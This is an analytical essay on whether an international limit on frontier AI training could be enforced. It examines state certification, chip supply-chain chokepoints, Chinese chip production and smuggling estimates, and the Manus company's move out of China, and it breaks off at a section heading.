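Chip controls have little effect on a country that already has enough chips, but that country may still need foreign customers for its AI products. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to those customers as leverage. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than firms, after checking that they had adopted the agreed safety standards and could enforce them. Certified states could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states chips.

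The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but doesn't punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related rules. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly, even if no treaty requires it to.

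For AI, each state would license developers, large data centres and training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues later set their ban. The organization would only have to assess whether each government was controlling its own developers, rather than assess every developer in the world. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms directly.

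Trager and colleagues would start with a small group of states if necessary and expand from there. To keep members from leaving enforcement to one another, they suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that wanted to trade freely with the group would have to write the restrictions on uncertified states into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and avoiding it would take political effort. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues suggesting that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

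Loss of trade seriously threatens a company that wants to sell AI services abroad, but it matters much less to a government that wants a powerful model for its own use. The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a state with a valid certificate could continue a secret government project. Trager and colleagues also note that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it.

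The mandatory version would be harder to launch because every founding member would have to change its trade laws. If a key state later left, others might stop enforcing the restrictions, and the regime might quickly shrink to a voluntary one or collapse. Trager and colleagues think the departure of a few key markets could be enough to cause this.

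## The case that the short list of governments misleads

A sceptic can accept that two governments have jurisdiction over all eight capable developers and still think that counting governments is the wrong way to judge whether a limit would work. The governments would still have to stop eight firms. The firms or their chips may move to other countries, other countries may build frontier models of their own, and the two governments are rivals who may struggle to agree even though there are only two of them.

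### Each government still has to stop its own firms

A government that signs a treaty has only promised to control its developers. To keep the promise, it has to learn of a large training run before the run finishes, have the legal power to forbid it, and check that the run has stopped. It must do this for every developer in its jurisdiction, so the amount of enforcement needed still depends on the number of organizations.

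Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the two counts using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that sums the squares of each producer's percentage share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would be just as concentrated. The index for organizations producing frontier models in 2025 was about 490, equivalent to 20 equal developers. Chinese organizations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, so the index by country was a little over 4,000, equivalent to about two and a half equal countries. The sample has 164 models for that year, so many of their developers were probably well short of the frontier, but a ceiling as low as the draft treaty's would apply to many of them too.

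American officials have little formal authority over training. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day scheme for giving the government access to them after training but before release. The Chinese government has more ways to press its firms, including model registration and control over who gets compute. The article predicts that it will steer them rather than take them over, because heavy control could drive away researchers and slow the labs down. That reason would not apply if the Chinese government wanted frontier training to stop.

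The US government has shown that it can act quickly against one firm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The more widely used one returned on 1 July. Officials might not have to deal with every developer separately, because they could order the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute to cut off a customer.

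This was an easy test, though. Anthropic was selling the models openly and controlled the weights. No order could have recalled a model with published weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nobody had to find a hidden training run, either. The hardest case is a run that the government itself is hiding. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the threats to their treaty.

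### Firms and chips can go to states off the list

If two governments impose a limit, a developer has a reason to move to a country without one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such moves regulatory arbitrage and notes that they are harder to deal with when countries do not coordinate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI was arguing against even modest compliance rules at the time, so the warning is weak evidence of what it would do.

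The rules a developer would find elsewhere vary widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. It identifies 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Of these, 85 (22%) were binding law, and the European Union and Brazil had more than half of those. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

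Very little of this law applies to the companies that train models. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only the European Union and South Korea tie duties to training compute. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can argue otherwise. The Korean threshold is 10^26, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations would therefore fall under the stricter European rules but not the Korean ones. The United Arab Emirates, which plans one of the world's largest AI campuses, has no binding national provisions. Its only two binding provisions are in the data-protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

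Schwab and colleagues group the differences under four headings:

- whether anything happens to a company that fails to report an incident
- whether the rules come from a general AI law or from regulators of particular industries
- who has to evaluate a model, and whether anyone must act on the result
- whether prohibitions cover what people do with AI or what a model is able to do

Eleven jurisdictions have a public body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

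The survey covers civilian rules as of July 2026, and written law is an imperfect guide to what governments can make firms do. Japan has no binding provisions, yet an expert there told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. None of the surveyed rules limits training, so any country that joined a coalition would need new law. The differences between countries' rules show how much work that would take, but not that a country would refuse, or that a developer could get enough chips there if the country did refuse.

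### The list can grow

A country need not wait for a foreign developer to arrive. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a group of mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models together. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who co-wrote the draft treaty.) The memo, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, calls these countries bridge powers. They have researchers, data and compute, but none could keep up with the frontier alone.

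They are acting because a country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, while one that avoids them may fall behind. After the June 2026 order, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk to relying on GPS. The United States could deny others the use of GPS in a crisis, so Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived its old one.

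Abecassis and colleagues count 79,000 H100-equivalents in known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those 79,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six months. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the five sites could do the same run in about a month.

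Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder than matching one past model. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return.

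Woodward and Rogoyski think that no state besides the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise says that no middle power can match either country alone, though together they can keep some independence. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that sufficient compute means American-made chips in practice, and that their plan assumes members can go on buying them. This is the plan's main weakness, because the United States could obstruct it by refusing to sell.

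That would not remove the chips already in Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a determined state can always build last year's model, because training keeps getting more efficient. Such a model would do little to help a state compete, but it may be enough to break a fixed limit.

A new developer is not automatically a holdout. The memo proposes a commitment to responsible development, and its members might well join a coalition. But each new host state is another government that has to agree. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a holdout country that was far behind but gets enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to leave the agreement on four months' notice. The newcomer's progress might even count in international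 law as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty, so one addition to the list of governments could end the agreement for everyone.

### Two rivals may still fail to agree

Having only two players does not resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the technology is, and how bad the catastrophe would be.

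A simplified version with two equal rivals shows how this works. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning eventually. A state that races always beats one that pauses, unless there is a catastrophe. The table gives one state's average payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
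| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

A state always does better by racing if its rival races, but if the rival pauses, racing is better only when C is below about 2.3. Below that value, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to pause would collapse unless someone enforced it. Above it, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state is willing to pause if it is confident that the other will. Neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause or by being the only one to stop racing.

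Roussel and colleagues find in their fuller model that racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level. They think the room for a mutual pause is small now but growing, because more people believe that losing control would be disastrous. Their evidence comes mostly from polls and experts' statements, which may not reflect what governments believe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, since a race would risk both war and loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race.

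If the situation is a trust dilemma, having few players helps. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while twelve firms have 66, and each firm would need to trust eleven others. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement has to change what each side gains by cheating, because better information about the rival is not enough.

But a government's refusal does more damage than a firm's, because it lets all of its firms continue. If each developer would need five years on average to build a dangerous model, the expected wait for the first such model falls from five years when one firm refuses to stop to less than nine months when a government refuses to stop seven.

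### Adding enforcement and leaks to the sum

The earlier made-up example gave a 59% chance that five governments would all comply, compared with 28% for twelve firms, but it left out disobedient firms and leaks abroad. Suppose that each of the twelve firms obeys its government with probability 0.97, and that nothing leaks to an outside country with probability 0.7. The chance of success is then

0.9⁵ × 0.97¹² × 0.7 ≈ 0.59 × 0.69 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29

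On these numbers, counting governments gives no better odds than counting firms. A 3% chance of failure per firm cuts the overall chance by nearly a third. But the comparison is unfair to the governments, because a pact among twelve firms could also leak abroad. If the same factor of 0.7 applies to the firms, their chance falls to 20%.

The sum also treats every actor as independent. Shared alarm would make success more likely, and the temptation to take the lead once others stop would make it less likely. If each actor complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them comply can fall anywhere in these ranges:

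| Actors | Failures never coincide | Independent | All comply or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 governments | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 governments | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 12 firms | 0% | 28% | 90% |

The number of actors makes no difference if they all move together, but a short list is much safer than a long one if one actor's restraint tempts the others. The three factors in the calculation can also affect one another. Strict enforcement at home might push developers abroad, so a government that got its firms to obey could face a higher chance of leaks, which would make the 29% estimate too optimistic.

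### Where the two sides part

Invented probabilities cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about facts. The short list is a good guide only if most of these questions have the answer yes:

1. Can the states that supply AI chips keep a holdout from getting enough of them, for as long as the limit has to last?
2. Can a government keep its hold on a capable developer that tries to move its legal seat, staff, technology or chips to another country?
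3. Can governments find and stop a developer that trains on rented chips in someone else's data centre?
4. Would the governments on the list agree to a limit, and keep enforcing it when they could gain by breaking it?

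## Whether the chip supply chain gives a few states a real hold

The states that supply AI chips could probably keep a newcomer from getting enough of them until at least 2030. They have much less influence over China, which already has enough chips to break most limits and is slowly learning to make more. They also have little control over chips that a country has already bought.

### From design to finished chip

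Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and three other American companies (Google, Amazon and AMD) design most of the rest. The designer sends the pattern for a new chip to a factory, or fab, which prints it layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects each layer of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. Other machines then etch away the unprotected parts and deposit new material.

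Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers of these chips used about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the rest, so TSMC could in principle stop making AI chips and keep most of its advanced production lines running.

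Japanese companies supply much of what a fab needs besides the lithography machine. Tokyo Electron, which makes coating, etching and deposition machines, ranked fourth among the world's chip equipment makers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu make machines that grind wafers thin enough to stack. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and a few other Japanese firms make most of the world's photoresist.

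An AI chip also needs very fast memory next to the processor. Manufacturers make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies, which are single pieces of silicon. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. TSMC then packages the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

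The table leaves out China's own producers.

| Step | Main companies | States that could close the step |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan, for the most part |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan together |
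| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and United States together |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

### Which states belong on the list

South Korea belongs on short lists of supplier states, which often include only the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, because it makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three HBM makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects memory supply to limit AI chip production through 2027.

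Germany has as strong a technical hold on the chip supply chain as the Netherlands, because ASML can't build an EUV machine without Zeiss's mirrors. But a German refusal would stop the same machines as a Dutch one, so Germany's consent would matter mainly if the Dutch government changed its mind.

Closing one step of the supply chain is enough to cut off a holdout's chip production, so not every state on the list has to refuse. Suppose each chip takes a fixed amount of every input, and let sᵢ be the share of the world's capacity at step i that a holdout can still buy or build. The holdout can then make at most min(s₁, …, sₙ) of the world's chips. If it can get half of the machines, a third of the packaging and 1% of the memory, it can make at most 1% of the chips. Taiwan could close fabrication by itself, but South Korea could not close memory without the United States, because Micron, an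 American company, would still be selling.

The weakest-link rule therefore helps the coalition here, because a single supplier can help enforce a limit by refusing to sell, just as a single developer can defeat one by refusing to stop. The other suppliers are still useful as insurance, since a holdout that finds a substitute for one input still lacks the others.

Some refusals take effect much sooner than others. A country that can't buy finished chips feels it at once. Without foreign memory, its own chipmakers can continue until their stocks run out. A refusal to sell EUV machines does nothing to a fab that already has them, until they break down. (Chinese fabs have none, so the refusal has worked well against them.)

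A buyer who expects to be cut off can also stockpile. American controls on HBM sales to China took effect around the turn of 2025, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. Epoch AI estimates that the whole stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they soon become outdated, but this is less reassuring if a buyer can stockpile the parts. A coalition that negotiated publicly for months before cutting off supplies would give every doubtful country time to do the same.

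### American rules on goods made abroad

The United States can close more steps than the table suggests, because it claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology. The disk drives that Seagate sold to Huawei were one example. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36,184,680 for selling about $72 million of sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates without an American licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Bosch needed the licence even though it exported the goods from outside the United States and the sensors were of a kind common in phones and cars.

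The case is good evidence that foreign companies take these rules seriously, since Bosch reported itself and cooperated with the investigation. But enforcement was slow. The sales ran from September 2020 to September 2024, and the penalty came almost six years after the first sale. If the goods had been AI chips, Huawei could have trained several generations of models in that time.

American companies evade the rules as well. Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, shipped chipmaking machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a restricted Chinese customer. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. The threat of a fine deters companies like these because they have large American businesses to protect. A company with no American customers, suppliers or bank accounts has much less reason to obey.

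The United States still needs its allies, above all to restrict maintenance. ASML machines already in China print every advanced chip the country makes, and they need regular servicing. American toolmakers cannot legally service advanced Chinese fabs, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would stop foreign companies from selling certain tools to five leading Chinese chip companies or servicing their machines. According to Senate Democrats, allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls, after which the Commerce Department would have to impose them without the allies' agreement. The bill had not become law as of August.

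The bill would make allied consent unnecessary in American law. But the engineers and spare parts are mostly in the Netherlands and Japan, and those governments could order their companies not to comply, as the European Union has done over some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In some industries, both countries also have more to lose from the controls than the United States does. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes how Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 at American urging, although some Japanese officials and executives feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers. ASML still made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. Park argues that the United States will have to offset such costs if it wants the cooperation to last.

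### Huawei against Nvidia

China is the hardest test of the suppliers' hold, because no other country under such controls has tried so hard to replace the whole chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of the estimate's confidence intervals.

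Epoch AI reached the figure for Huawei by adding up the memory Huawei could get. About 750,000 of the chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the last 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The smuggled amounts are mostly guesswork, based on sudden jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, but the total matches a press report of Huawei's plans.

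The forecasts for later years depend on what memory Huawei has.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei, in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
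| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The drop from 4% to 1% is in Huawei's share. Its production on Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, but the share stays low because Nvidia's output rises to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year. In the most optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 alone would exceed half of all the compute the world had bought by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls that case a rough calculation, and it would require Chinese memory makers to devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026.

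These figures are strong evidence that China will not overtake the United States with its own chips this decade. McGuire also argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. But a holdout needs only enough compute to exceed the limit. Running at 40% of their rated speed, chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over two weeks. Without the chips with slower memory, which Huawei designed for running models rather than training them, the rest could do it in about a month.

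Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. Huawei's software is less mature, and DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers have since had more success. The delivery company Meituan reports that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim in detail.

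### What the largest Chinese sites can do

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the largest data centres with Huawei chips, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. Water vapour over a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that the buildings were in use. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

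Horinger's estimated capacity was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Horinger may grow more slowly, to 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

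At 40% of rated speed, Horinger would need about six months to repeat Grok 4's training run. It could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in under nine hours. No plausible restriction on China's chip supply would prevent a run that small, so a limit as strict as the treaty's would depend on the Chinese government's agreement.

Horinger is also weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than it seems. Nearly all its chips are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. When analysts took one apart, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. Without such parts, the site would probably be much smaller.

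### Chinese substitutes

China's main problem in making processors is lithography. SMIC, its leading fab, can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML and exposes the same layer several times. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and the extra exposures add cost and defects.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC's process was good enough for a phone processor but not viable for data-centre chips, because too few would work. Their dies are larger, and so more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer at density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is about e^(−DA). In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres are good, but at the same defect density only 18%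 of dies the size of those in Huawei's 910C would be. For its newest chip, Huawei cut the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which raises the figure to 35%. Huawei can therefore make AI chips on SMIC's process, but each has less computing power and many dies still go to waste.

SMIC also risks losing access to ASML. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai has started producing DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies around 130 comparable machines in a typical year. The Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Many of their critical parts come from Japan, so the Japanese government has a hold over this substitute too.

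EUV is much further off. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype partly from old ASML machines. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By August 2026 the prototype had produced EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer.

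The EUV light also has to be strong enough for mass production. In October 2026, a start-up showed a source that it described as 90% Chinese, but Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts, compared with about 100 for one built by a team in Harbin and about 600 in ASML's production machines.

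Memory is improving faster. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses. Its HBM is still about two generations behind the best, but the gap between usable HBM and Nvidia's supply would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold in two years. The weakness of Huawei's processors would then limit the company more than it did in 2026.

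Huawei hopes to get around lithography by stacking two or more processor layers. It is starting with a phone processor in 2026 and plans to extend the technique to its AI chips in 2030. China has large packaging companies, and most of the machines it needs for stacking are not under export control. One of the most important types comes from EV Group, an Austrian company. Austria is not usually counted as a supplier state, but it might have to be if stacking works. A list based on today's chips could miss states that supply the machines for such substitutes.

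The suppliers have a much firmer hold on other countries than on China. None of these countries is close to building a complete chain of its own, and Huawei is not yet an alternative seller. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't satisfy Chinese buyers. This could change around 2030 if China's memory production grows as fast as some analysts expect. After that, a coalition without China might be unable to deny chips to anyone.

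### Smuggling

Smugglers have already moved enough chips to supply several holdouts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China illegally through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI based the estimate on evidence about both sellers and buyers. On the sellers' side, it collected court cases and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from a case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Most of the rest comes from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seemed to have 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling,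 which gave a median of about 530,000.

On the buyers' side, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but they rely on some of the same cases and press reports. Neither is much help in estimating the largest unknown, the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI thought could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

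If all the Supermicro servers had reached one site, they would have given it more compute than Horinger has. But many dealers sold a few hundred chips at a time to different companies. Scattered chips are of little use for a training run like Grok 4's, though small shipments would matter under a limit as low as the draft treaty's.

The figures come from China, where selling these chips is legal even though exporting them there without a licence breaks American law. If China joined a coalition, its police and customs officers could go after the dealers, and smugglers would have to supply smaller countries that buy less and attract more attention. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how a coalition would fare without China, but a pessimistic one if China joined.

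### Chips already in place

If every supplier stopped selling tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Countries other than the United States and China had perhaps 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% of the world total. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 exceeds everything all chipmakers sold before then. If those countries get the same share of it, they will gain another 4 million.

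Supplier states lose much of their hold over a buyer once the chips are delivered. In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies there to receive advanced AI chips without individual licences, in recognition of the country's military partnership with the United States. If relations soured, the Emirates would keep any chips already delivered. The United States could refuse repairs and software updates, which would make a large cluster harder to run but would not quickly shut it down.

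Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of a country's chips fail each year and it can't replace them. A country that starts with 200,000 H100-equivalents still has about 118,000 after five years. Those could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four months, compared with two and a half at the start. A determined government could slow the losses by running its chips more gently or taking parts from broken machines. So a cut-off works slowly against a country that already has a large stock, while the halt that Scher and colleagues want might have to last for decades.

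Better algorithms can make a stock of chips more useful even as it shrinks. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a, the stock's effective size is multiplied by (1 − f) × a each year. With 10% failures and the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, it grows by a factor of 2.7 each year. After three years, the remaining chips could do what nearly 4 million could do today.

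At that pace, more than two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year for the holdout's ability to train AI to decline. If the improvement were only 25% a year, failures of more than 20% would be enough. A ban on research into training methods could therefore matter more than a ban on selling chips to a country that already has plenty. The research ban would also be harder to enforce, since the research needs few chips and its results can be shared in a short text.

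New algorithms might also weaken the hold on components. Epoch AI notes that new ways of building or running models could reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that Huawei could use more of the ordinary memory that Chinese factories already produce. Nvidia would benefit too, and Huawei might not narrow the gap. But a holdout could reach a given capability without the HBM that South Korea and the United States control.

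## Whether a capable firm can move out of reach

The American and Chinese governments could probably stop a frontier developer from leaving with its business intact. They have less control over model weights and the people who know how to build the models, and a group that left with only the weights and that expertise might still be able to break a limit.

A developer that wants to escape its home government has to move its legal seat, chips, technology and staff. The legal seat is the easiest, since registering a company abroad is mostly paperwork. Chips are the hardest. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and other American companies owned most of them. The technology is mainly files. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Staff can leave on an ordinary flight, but they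 need visas and a reason to go.

| Part of the firm | What a home government can do | What it can't easily prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Go on treating the firm as its own, or block its sale | A new registration abroad |
| Chips | Refuse an export licence, or order the owners to cut off access | Use of chips that foreign companies own abroad |
| Technology | Require a licence for transfers and prosecute people who evade it | Secret copying, or a researcher's memory of a method |
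| Staff | Restrict what they may share or, in China, stop some of them at the border | Resignation followed by a job abroad |

### Manus leaves China

Manus, a company with Chinese founders, tried to move most of these things in 2025. It makes AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing code. Founder Xiao Hong set up a company in Beijing in April 2022, and engineers there built the early version of the agent. A Singapore company followed around 2023. Manus released its agent on 6 March 2025, and within weeks the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company.

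The investment put Manus under pressure from both the United States and China. *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026) reports that Benchmark wanted the company to close its Chinese operations completely, while Chinese regulators did not want large numbers of engineers to go abroad. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) says the US Treasury was reportedly looking into the funding round.

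In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It planned to bring just over 40 of its roughly 120 staff in China and laid off most of the others. Singapore's quota of work permits made moving even those employees difficult. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

On 29 December 2025 Manus, formally a Singaporean company, announced that it was joining the American company Meta, which paid about $2 billion. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's assurance that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would end its operations in China.

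Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March, officials summoned the two co-founders from Singapore to Beijing and did not let them leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

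On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Its decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that China had never before used its foreign-investment security rules to reverse a completed deal.

Meta began separating Manus from its internal systems in June. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that Tencent and other former investors bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August and formally resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part in the buyback. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake, so Manus's largest shareholder became a Chinese company,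 which was not the case when Manus left China.

### How far China's reach extended

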